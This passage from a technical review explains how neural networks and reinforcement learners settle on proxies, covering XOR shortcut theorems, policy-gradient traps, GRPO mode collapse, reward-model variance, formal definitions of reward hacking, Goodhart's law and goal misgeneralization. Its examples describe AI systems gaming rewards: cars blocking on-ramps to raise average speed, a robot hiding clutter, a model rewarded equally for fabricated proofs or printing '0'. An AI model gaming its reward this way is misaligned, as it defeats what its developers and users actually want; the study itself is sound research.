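| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

All the weights shrank, partly because the method penalizes large ones, but with balanced data the proxy weights fell almost to zero. A small amount of balanced data gave most of the benefit.

### A proof for XOR with a linear proxy

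Qiu and colleagues analyzed separate moments in training and assumed that the network had already divided into two parts. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyzed a complete training run without that assumption. The label is the XOR of two input bits, a third bit is the proxy, and the other d − 3 bits are random. Both layers of a two-layer ReLU network are trained together by ordinary SGD on new examples.

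The theorem requires small starting weights, a sufficiently wide network, a small learning rate and large batches, each with more than d examples, where d is the number of inputs. It also requires the proxy to be almost always right, with the minority share, 1 − λ, shrinking faster than 1/log d as d grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this a maximally strong correlation, although some examples still contradict the proxy.

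Training then goes through three phases, where η is the learning rate:

1. In a very short phase of order √(log d/d)/η steps, each neuron's weight on the proxy bit takes the same sign as its output weight.
2. For about log(log d)/η steps, the proxy weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar percentage rate, but the constant part of their push is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network predicts from the proxy alone.
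3. For the rest of training, the proxy weights grow more slowly because the network already classifies most examples confidently. That same confidence shrinks the gradient toward XOR exponentially.

The run lasts about as long as the network would take to learn XOR if the proxy were absent. At the end, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the proxy is right and 0% where it is wrong.

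The theorem doesn't cover what happens after that, or cases where the minority share stays fixed as d grows. In simulations with 100 input bits and a large enough minority share, the proxy weights grew past their best value and then shrank, and several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. The proxy remained in other neurons, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also derived a formula for the time at which XOR overtakes the proxy, using a simplified model of a single neuron. The proxy starts at its equilibrium, where the network's output is γ = log(λ/(1 − λ)). If the neuron's XOR weight starts at w, the crossing takes approximately

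log(√γ ÷ w) ÷ (2λ(1 − λ)γ × η) steps.

With w = 0.001 and η = 0.05, the delay is about 370 steps for λ = 0.9, 1,700 for λ = 0.99 and 11,400 for λ = 0.999. The delay is finite for any fixed minority share but grows without limit as the share approaches zero. A training run of fixed length can therefore end before the crossing, even though a longer run would have reached it.

### Full batches and small batches in a game-theory model

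In a different model, batch size can determine which feature wins. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, treat each training example as a player with two strategies. Its gradient can mainly strengthen either a subnetwork for the core feature or one for the proxy, which they call a shortcut. The player's payoff is the drop in its own loss. In each round, more players adopt the strategy with the higher average payoff, and occasionally a player switches at random.

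The following payoffs come from one possible setting of the model, in which the proxy subnetwork has already had more training:

| Example's strategy | Update trains the core subnetwork | Update trains the proxy subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.1 | −0.55 |
| Proxy | 0.275 | 0.55 |

Every player does best if all choose the core strategy. But in full-batch training, each update averages over all the examples, so every player faces the same mix of strategies. The core strategy then does better only if more than 57% of players already use it. To leave the all-proxy state, 57% of players would have to switch by chance, compared with only 43% to leave the all-core state. When random switches are rare, the model is therefore in the all-proxy state almost all the time.

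Small batches change this because a few core players can land in the same batch. They then earn 1.1 each, twice what the proxy players earn in their own batches. Escaping the all-proxy state now takes at most one batch of random switches, however large the training set. Li, Gai and Zhang proved that, under suitable conditions, full-batch training ends with every player using the proxy, while small-batch training on a large enough data set ends with every player using the core feature.

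An experiment tested this on colored images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and color agreed with the label 90% of the time. Test accuracy was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with batches of 128. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence because color and label were correlated in the test images just as they were in the training images. The full-batch result also counts against a literal reading of the full-batch theorem, because a network that used only color would score 90%. To reach 97.10%, the network must have correctly classified at least 71% of the images with misleading colors.

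### Whether the two theorems conflict

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that SGD with batches can leave a network fully dependent on the proxy, while Li, Gai and Zhang proved that small batches favor the core feature. The assumptions differ enough that both can be true:

| | Qiu and colleagues | LaBonte and Muthukumar | Li, Gai and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Experiments and partial calculations | Theorem about a network | Theorems about a game |
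| Agreement of proxy and label | Up to 0.99 | Approaches 1 as inputs grow | Not part of the game |
| Core subnetwork | Forms during training | Would have to form during training | Exists from the start |
| Length of training | Until the network learns the core feature | About as long as XOR alone needs | Unlimited |
| Batches | 64 new examples | Very large, all new examples | Whole data set or small parts of it |

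The most important difference between the XOR theorem and the game is the state of the core subnetwork. In the theorem, the network relies on the proxy because the proxy keeps the core weights from growing, whereas the game begins after those weights have grown. Li, Gai and Zhang warn that it may be hard to stop a network from relying on a shortcut it learned a lot about early on, and that their random groups only approximate real batches.

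The XOR theorem needs batches so large that sampling noise hardly affects the gradient. In this respect it resembles the full-batch case of the game, and there the two results agree. The XOR simulations with a larger minority share are harder to reconcile with the game. They used 5,000 examples per batch for 100 input bits, so their gradients were also fairly exact, yet the core feature overtook the proxy. Exact gradients alone therefore don't make a network keep the proxy. The simulations drew new examples at every step, while the game describes a fixed training set, which may account for the difference.

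### When the proxy replaces the core feature

The evidence suggests that an easy proxy only delays learning of the intended feature when the network is wide enough and has unlimited data, including some examples that contradict the proxy. If training stops before the network learns the intended feature, the network is left with the proxy alone. Average accuracy gives little warning of this, because a network that relies only on a proxy that is correct for 99% of training examples will have 99% training accuracy. Accuracy on the examples where the proxy fails would reveal the problem immediately.

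Limited data can make the replacement permanent. If a proxy matches the label in 99% of 20,000 training examples, only about 200 contradict it, and a network can fit those by memorizing their irrelevant details. This removes the remaining error and, with it, the gradient that would have taught the network the core feature. Li, Gai and Zhang make the same point about colored digits, where a network that knows only color must use noise to fit the images with misleading colors. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments with 20,000 examples of parities, many networks finished training with a low correlation with the core feature, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights.

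Last-layer retraining can show how much of the core feature such a network has learned. Qiu and colleagues tried it on two hard tasks, a staircase with 60,000 examples and λ = 0.9, and a set of images with λ = 0.95 in which the core feature was cat or dog and the proxy was truck or car. The figures are correlations with the core feature on balanced data:

| Training | Staircase | Images |
|---|---|---|
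| Without a correlated proxy | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| With the proxy | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| With the proxy, then last layer retrained on balanced data | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Retraining the output weights recovered about 30% of the loss on the staircase and a little over half on the images. The information needed to recover the rest was probably missing from the network's hidden layers, so new output weights couldn't supply it.

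A network's starting weights also affect how much it relies on the proxy. On Waterbirds, networks with random starting weights failed to learn the core feature, while networks already trained on a large general image collection were much less sensitive to the proxy. Those networks could detect many visual features before training on Waterbirds. In small networks, neurons that have specialized in the proxy can stop receiving any gradient toward the core feature, which may leave too few others to learn it.

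When the proxy and the core feature are perfectly correlated, as in the mazes where every door was red, no training example favors one over the other, and the gradient toward the core feature vanishes as the network becomes confident. More training and more data of the same kind therefore don't help. A network may still learn both features if they are about equally easy to learn.

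## How reinforcement learning falls into a trap

A reinforcement learner receives a score only for behavior it has tried, whereas a supervised learner receives the correct label for every training example, including the ones it gets wrong. Evolving populations have the same limitation as reinforcement learners, because selection acts only on strings that exist. For one simple kind of reinforcement learner, schema contests describe the training exactly.

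*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) compares how strongly two kinds of training push a model's parameters. Suppose the model picks the correct one of two actions with probability J. Training on the correct answer pushes the parameters with a strength proportional to 1 − J. A policy gradient pushes them with a strength proportional to J(1 − J), because the model has to pick the correct action before the reward can reinforce it. If J is 0.01, the policy gradient is a hundred times weaker.

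### The four-bit trap under a policy gradient

A policy gives a probability to each possible behavior. Take a policy that writes k bits and makes each one a 1 independently, with probability p_i for bit i. Its expected reward J is the average score of the strings it writes. Every string's probability contains either p_i or 1 − p_i as a factor, so

∂J/∂p_i = (average reward when bit i is 1) − (average reward when bit i is 0)

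This is an order-one competition between schemata. If every p_i is 0.5, the averages match those in Liepins and Vose's definitions. Otherwise, each string is weighted by how often the current policy produces it, which accounts for the changing populations that Grefenstette emphasized. On Goldberg's three-bit function, the derivative for the first bit is −8 when every p_i is 0.5, but 3.4 when the other two bits are each 1 with probability 0.7.

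On the four-bit trap, a string scores 3 minus its number of 1s, except that 1111 scores 4 instead of −1. If all four bits have the same probability p, the average number of 1s is 4p and the policy writes 1111 with probability p⁴. The expected reward is therefore

J = 3 − 4p + 5p⁴

The derivative of the expected reward, −4 + 20p³, is zero at p ≈ 0.585. Training that starts from a lower p ends at 0000, the proxy, with a reward of 3, while training that starts from a higher p ends at 1111, the goal, with a reward of 4. Setting one bit to 1 subtracts one point but adds five if the other three bits are already 1, so it raises the expected reward only if the other three are all 1 more than a fifth of the time. In practice, training usually adjusts the log-odds of each bit, which multiplies the derivative by p(1 − p). This changes the speed of training but not its direction.

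A policy that starts at p = 0.55 writes the goal 9% of the time at first and the proxy only 4% of the time, yet training still ends at the proxy, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the failure. The starting reward doesn't predict whether a policy will reach the goal either. A policy with p = 0.5 earns 1.31 on average and one with p = 0.6 earns 1.25, but only the second reaches the goal.

For k bits, with a reward of k − 1 for the proxy and k for the goal, J = k − 1 − kp + (k + 1)p^k. The threshold for p is then (k + 1)^(−1/(k − 1)), which rises toward 1 as k grows. Starting from p = 0.5, training reaches the goal only if the goal's reward exceeds 2^(k−1) − 1.

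| Bits | Proxy reward | Goal reward | Starting p must exceed | From p = 0.5, goal must pay more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.585 | 7 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 0.77 | 511 |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 0.85 | 524,287 |

The thresholds match the earlier classification of the two-, three- and four-bit traps as not deceptive, borderline and deceptive. Increasing the reward for the goal helps, but on long strings the policy produces the goal so rarely that the reward has to be enormous.

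### One parameter for every string

The trap disappears if the policy has a separate parameter θ for each of the 16 strings. A softmax policy makes the probability π(a) of each string a proportional to e^θ(a). Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, start from the gradient for one such parameter:

∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) × (r(a) − J)

Here r(a) is the reward for a. If all strings in the four-bit trap start out equally likely, the average reward J is 1.31, so the gradient is 0.17 for 1111, the goal, and 0.11 for 0000. The parameter for 1111 rises fastest from the first step, and it never falls, because the highest reward is never below average.

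With the same scores as before, a softmax policy that always writes 0000 can shift a little probability to 1111 and earn slightly more than 3. A policy with independent bits can't do this without also writing strings such as 0001 and 0111, which score less.

Mei and colleagues proved that with exact gradients, which average over all actions instead of a sample, softmax training approaches the best action from any starting policy. After t steps, the shortfall in reward is at most a constant divided by t, but the constant can be very large. In one example, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to the best action after 100 steps. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the policy moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it. At the swapped starting point, the gradient for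 the action worth 0.9 is more than four times the gradient for the action worth 1.0, because the policy picks it five times as often.

Training can be far slower on tasks with several decisions in a row. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a chain of situations with at most three actions in each. Even with exact gradients and an even start, the number of training steps can grow faster than exponentially with how far ahead the rewards matter. Each main situation takes at least about as long as the one two places before it, raised to the power of 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one main situation took 1,000 steps, the ones two, four and six places later would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

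A problem with two decisions shows how one delay can cause a much longer one. Suppose the model first chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option. The risky option is worth 0 until the model learns to make the second decision correctly, and 2 after that. Until then, the policy gradient lowers the probability of the risky option, which is roughly 1/(2t) after time t. The model practices the second decision only when it takes the risky option, so its total practice grows roughly as (ln t)/2. If it needs the equivalent of 10 time units of constant practice, learning takes about e²⁰, or 485 million, time units.

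The softmax also needs one parameter per string, about a trillion for 40-bit strings, and what it learns about one string doesn't carry over to similar ones. Removing the trap this way is practical only for small problems.

### Early commitment

Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient to account for how the parameters affect the policy, which avoids the long waits when gradients are exact. On a softmax policy, it increases each action's parameter in proportion to its reward, however rarely the policy picks that action. In practice, an algorithm has to estimate this update from the actions it samples. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that the sampled version can settle permanently on any action, including the worst.

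In the sampled version, only the chosen action's parameter rises, by the learning rate times r(a)/π(a). Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.9, both start equally likely, and the learning rate is 1. If the first sample is the worse action, its probability jumps from 50% to 86%. Sampling it again raises it to 95%, and a third time to 98%. Multiplying the probabilities of picking it at each step gives about 39%, so in about 39% of runs the algorithm never tries the better action.

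Ordinary softmax policy gradient settles on one action more slowly. If it keeps sampling the same action, the probability of trying another shrinks only as 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so it eventually tries another action. Mei and colleagues showed that, without outside information about which action is best, a broad class of algorithms can either be certain to reach the best action or converge faster than 1/t, but not both. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, builds on natural policy gradient. Mei and colleagues suggest that this is why its results can vary so much between random seeds.

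Many algorithms subtract a baseline from each reward before updating the policy. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compares baselines that produce equally noisy gradients and finds that a lower baseline makes a policy more likely to repeat its earlier choices. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that using the current expected reward as the baseline lets sampled natural policy gradient reach the best action. In the two-action example, that baseline always lies between 0.9 and 1, so each sample of the worse action now lowers that action's probability.

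Those results assume that an action always earns the same reward. With noisy rewards, ordinary policy gradient can also commit early. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a problem with many poor actions and two good ones, whose average rewards differ by a small gap Δ. As the policy abandons the poor actions, their probability shifts to the two good ones, and noise largely determines which one gains it. Unless the learning rate is on the order of Δ² or smaller (around 0.0001 for a gap of 0.01), the policy has a substantial chance of putting nearly all its probability on the slightly worse action and staying there for a very long time. If the two good actions were the only ones, a rate just below Δ would be small enough.

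Lattimore proved this for a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm. *Small steps no more* (2025) shows that the ordinary sampled algorithm eventually reaches the best action with any constant learning rate. This may take much longer than anyone trains, so a finite run can still end at the proxy.

### How starting probabilities break ties

The same gradient determines what happens when two behaviors earn equal rewards. If a and b both earn r, their parameters rise at rates π(a)(r − J) and π(b)(r − J). The logarithm of the ratio π(a)/π(b) therefore grows at the rate

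(π(a) − π(b)) × (r − J)

While r is above the current average, the more likely behavior becomes even more likely relative to the other. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) proved a general version of this result, for outcomes with any rewards, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*.

Such ties matter because, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out, a flawed reward may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. Suppose a model starts with a 6% chance of a proxy and a 4% chance of the intended behavior, both worth 1, and otherwise fails and earns 0. For a softmax policy with exact gradients, the quantity e^(−θ(a)) − e^(−θ(b)) stays constant during training, which determines the whole path:

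| Failures | Proxy | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 4% |
| 50% | 34.6% | 15.4% |
| 10% | 73.5% | 16.5% |
| 1% | 91.5% | 7.5% |

The intended behavior becomes more common at first, while it and the proxy are both replacing failures. It then declines, although the reward never favors the proxy over it. Sinha and colleagues describe the imbalance between the two as growing exponentially. Here the growth slows as failures become rare, and the ratio of proxy to intended behavior eventually grows only with the square root of training time.

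The intended behavior can become less likely relative to a proxy even if it earns slightly more reward. If b is the best action and a is worse by Δ, the logarithm of π(b)/π(a) changes at the rate (π(b) − π(a))(r(b) − J) + π(a)Δ. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) also contains this expression. In the slow run with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the first term was initially −0.034 and the second only 0.005, so the reward difference was too small to make up for the difference in starting probability.

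Sampling makes the imbalance harder to reverse. GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a controlled test with three equally correct answers. GRPO raised the total probability of a correct answer but concentrated it on one of the three. The other two became so rare that the algorithm almost never sampled them, and they did not recover. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that in a simplified setting, GRPO with a small enough learning rate always ends up producing a single answer, unless a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

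Sinha and colleagues saw a similar collapse on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, where a policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region despite a bonus for random behavior. When a proxy and the intended behavior earn the same reward, the starting model's initial tendencies can therefore determine which one it learns.

### When learning one skill suppresses another

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token's probabilities depend on the earlier ones. It can therefore mix 0000 with 1111, as the softmax policy can. But it uses the same parameters for many prompts, so an update that helps on one prompt can hurt on another.

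Schaul and colleagues analyzed the smallest example of this. There are two situations and two actions, and each situation has a different correct action. One shared parameter makes the first action more likely in both situations, so learning one skill interferes with the other. If J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations, the first changes at the rate

J₁(1 − J₁) × [2J₁(1 − J₁) − J₂(1 − J₂)]

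If the model starts with J₁ = 0.05 and J₂ = 0.2, the bracket is 0.095 − 0.16, so the first skill gets worse while the second improves. Once the model masters the second skill, the interference fades, but by then the first skill is so rare that it produces almost no reward to learn from. Total performance plateaus near half its maximum. Schaul and colleagues call this ray interference.

Supervised learning on the same problem replaces the bracket with 2(1 − J₁) − (1 − J₂). This is positive whenever J₁ is below 0.5, so a weak skill always improves, however well the other is doing. The plateaus also vanished when Schaul and colleagues removed the shared parameter or collected data with random actions. About 20% of runs that started with low performance went through an extremely flat plateau. With eight situations and eight actions, networks often learned the later skills one at a time, and each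 plateau lasted much longer than the one before.

These plateaus are near saddle points, so training eventually leaves them. In supervised learning, an easy feature weakened the gradient toward the intended feature, but here the easier skill can reverse the gradient. Schaul and colleagues caution that many deep reinforcement learning systems show no such plateaus, possibly because common training techniques already reduce the interference.

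### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model can still learn very slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model.

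The gradient depends on differences in reward between answers that the model is likely to write. If those answers all receive nearly the same reward, the reward variance is low and the objective is almost flat. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance a thousandfold makes this lower bound ten times as large. With a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of p, the variance is p(1 − p), so the objective is also almost flat for a task the model almost always fails.

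The experiment tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. A second version of this reward model ranked answers identically but with smaller differences between their scores.

| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for true preferences | 0.256 | 100% |
| Same ranking, smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% |
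| Learned from the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |

The version with smaller differences improved the model's true reward more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. Across all the reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the early gain in true reward, while accuracy alone correlated weakly or negatively. The less accurate models lose their advantage with enough training, because the true reward levels off sooner under them and may fall.

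Reward variance depends on the language model as well as the reward. The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's typical answers and almost identical scores to another's. In the experiments, different language models did best with different reward models.

Training can move toward the proxy even when reward variance is high. On the four-bit trap with p = 0.5, the reward variance is 1.2 and the policy receives a clear signal that favors the proxy.

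### What the starting model can already do

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or mainly makes them use existing ones more reliably. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) finds that coverage, roughly how much probability the starting model already gives to good answers, is essential for efficient exploration. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that if the reward depends only on the final outcome, any training method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many scored answers to improve much on the starting model.

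Some evidence supports the view that training mostly amplifies existing abilities. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows in a theoretical model that correct answers that were already common are more likely to gain probability, and gain more of it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested models on factual questions. After reinforcement learning, one or two attempts were as likely to include the correct answer as 16 to 32 attempts had been before. For many questions, the models could already produce the correct answer before training but rarely did.

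*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) measures how the success of reinforcement learning depends on how often the model is correct before training. In each problem, a change in physical conditions makes a familiar formula wrong, so using that formula is a natural proxy for understanding the physics. The study grouped the problems by physical mechanism. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, learned all 10 mechanisms for which more than 10% of its answers were correct before training, but only 6 of the 32 for which fewer than 0.5% were. Some of the rare correct answers were right by coincidence, so rewarding them may not have taught the right method.

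Sampling explains part of this gap. If each training step samples 16 answers to a problem, a model with a 10% success rate writes at least one correct answer in about 81% of steps, while a model with a 0.5% rate does so in about 8%. When all 16 answers are wrong, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

Changing the starting model raised the limit on these physics problems, while changing the reward or training for longer did not. The researchers stated the correct formula so that the model could write better solutions, then trained it on those solutions paired with the original problems, which didn't state the formula. This added about 33 percentage points. Reinforcement learning on physics tasks also helped with other problems, raising a model with 9 billion parameters to the level of the much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash on a benchmark of similar traps. A low success rate on one problem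 may therefore improve with training on others.

A low starting success rate could mean that the reward is flat or that it is deceptive. If it is flat, partial credit for near misses may be enough to get training started. In the four-bit trap, which is deceptive, training from p = 0.55 lowers the probability of reaching the goal from 9% toward zero while raising the expected reward from 1.26 to 3.

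*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested partial credit by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters to write a particular string, which it initially produced about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when only an exact match earned a reward. When the reward instead depended on how few edits would turn the answer into the target, the match rate rose to nearly 50%. But another version of the model, which had received extra supervised training, matched the target less often with partial credit than with the exact-match reward, probably because close approximations already earned almost the full reward.

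## When the reward or the training data cannot separate proxy from goal

Better search can overcome a deceptive objective, but it cannot solve the problem when the reward scores a proxy as highly as the intended behavior, or when the two always coincide in training. Dharna and colleagues describe a household robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter. The robot could put things where they belong, but it could also earn the reward by hiding them under tables, and making it more capable would only make it better at hiding them.

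### When raising a proxy reward can backfire

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy reward can never lower the true one. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Whether two reward functions are hackable depends on which policies the learner can produce.

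In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. The robot can clean or leave each room, which gives it eight possible policies. Over these policies, the two rewards are unhackable because leaving out the kitchen creates ties but never reverses a ranking. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

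The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the whole house one day in six, otherwise nothing | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and halves the true reward.

The same construction works for almost any two rewards. If two non-constant rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. A robot that follows the best policy with some probability and the worst one otherwise can earn any reward in between. For any third policy, one such mixture has the same proxy reward and one has the same true reward. For the kitchen-only policy, these mixtures clean the whole house 0% and 33% of the time, respectively. If the two mixtures follow the best policy with different probabilities, a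 mixture halfway between them beats the third policy on one reward and loses on the other, so the rewards are hackable. The probabilities must therefore match for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies identically.

This argument covers robots that choose one of two policies at random at the start. Skalse and colleagues proved the same result for policies that randomize separately in each situation. Over all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank the policies the same way. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

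Useful unhackable proxies can exist when the learner has a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by requiring that the policies not all lie on one line when each is plotted by how often it takes each action in each situation. With only two policies, which always lie on one line, a reward that distinguishes them must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it.

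A hackable reward won't necessarily lead to a hack. The definition also counts policies with a high true reward and a low proxy reward, which an optimizer is unlikely to find. It also doesn't separate misspecification from deception. In the earlier example with Lua programs, printing "0" earned more than honest attempts that rarely passed. The reward ranks these two behaviors in the opposite order from the true pass rate, so it is hackable. But a model that always writes correct programs would still score highest on both the reward and the pass rate.

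### Where more optimization starts to hurt

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall while training keeps improving the proxy.

Suppose a language model gives three kinds of answers:

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
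|---|---|---|
| Padded | 3 | 1 |
| Concise | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The model starts with equal probabilities, so its average true reward is 1. If training changes the probabilities in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, wrong answers disappear first. At that point, 60% of answers are padded, 40% are concise, and the average true reward is 1.4. After that, the proxy can rise only if padded answers replace concise ones. Training ends with only padded answers, and the average true reward falls back to 1.

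Karwowski and colleagues use the same coordinates as the corrected theorem, so each policy is a point. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. From a point inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two directions is below 90°. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In the example, the path turns where no wrong answers are left.

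A designer who knows an upper limit θ on the angle can stop training in time. After each turn, the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance moved. The designer stops when this rate falls below sin θ times the rate on an unobstructed path. In the example, the angle is 49°, so the cutoff is 76% of the initial rate. After the turn, the rate is 33% of the initial rate, so training stops with the true reward at its peak of 1.4.

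Because the rule guards against every true reward within the angle, it can stop optimization even when the actual true reward would have kept rising. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the turn would have given up 0.4 of a possible 3 points. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. Without it, the true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Designers don't pick rewards at random, so the 19.3% doesn't show how often this happens in practice. If the angle is larger than the designer assumed, using the rule can allow as much harm as having no rule.

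### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under familiar behavior. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a correlated proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They say hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead propose comparing a policy's value with that of deploying no agent at all, because most theory compares policies with the optimum and so cannot separate disappointing outcomes from catastrophic ones.

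In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under normal driving did not reveal the problem.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the change in true reward:

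true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's behavior has moved from the base policy's. To calculate it, divide how often the new policy takes each action in each situation by how often the base policy does, subtract 1, and average the results over the new policy's behavior. The formula therefore suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus a penalty based on χ².

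Developers of language models usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of χ², which penalizes a policy less for behavior that was once rare. If a new policy does something half the time that the base policy did 1% of the time, χ² is 24 and the KL divergence is 1.6. If the base policy did it only 0.1% of the time, χ² rises to 249 but the KL divergence only to 2.8.

The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation, but small differences in actions can add up to large differences in outcomes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy by this measure, but glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also compared how often each policy reaches each situation. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent.

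The table shows the true reward in their experiments, with the best penalty strength for each method:

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
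| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies optimized on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in every setting. The case for χ² over KL is weaker for the language model, where the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between KL runs. The "true" reward in that experiment was only a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could exploit it too with enough training. Choosing the best penalty strength requires the true reward, which a designer normally doesn't have.

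Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculated the worst case exactly. Among all true rewards with correlation r to the proxy, the least favorable one gives

true gain = r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

The two formulas agree on which policies are certain to beat the base policy. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, both guarantee an improvement as long as χ² is below about 2.8. Below that point, the exact formula guarantees a larger gain, for example 0.53 instead of 0.43 at χ² = 1.2. In five environments, policies that Liu and colleagues trained against the worst case had better worst-case returns than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Neither formula covers behavior that the base policy never shows, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

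These penalties discourage anything the base policy rarely does, including the intended behavior if that is also rare. They are useful when the reward is misspecified and the exploits are unusual, but when the objective is deceptive, they can make a rare correct solution even harder to reach.

### The coin at the end of the level

A correct reward can still produce the wrong behavior if the training situations don't separate proxy from goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

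When the researchers moved the coin away from the end of the level, the agent still ran skillfully to the end and usually ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal. It is not reward hacking, since the agent gets no reward when it misses the coin.

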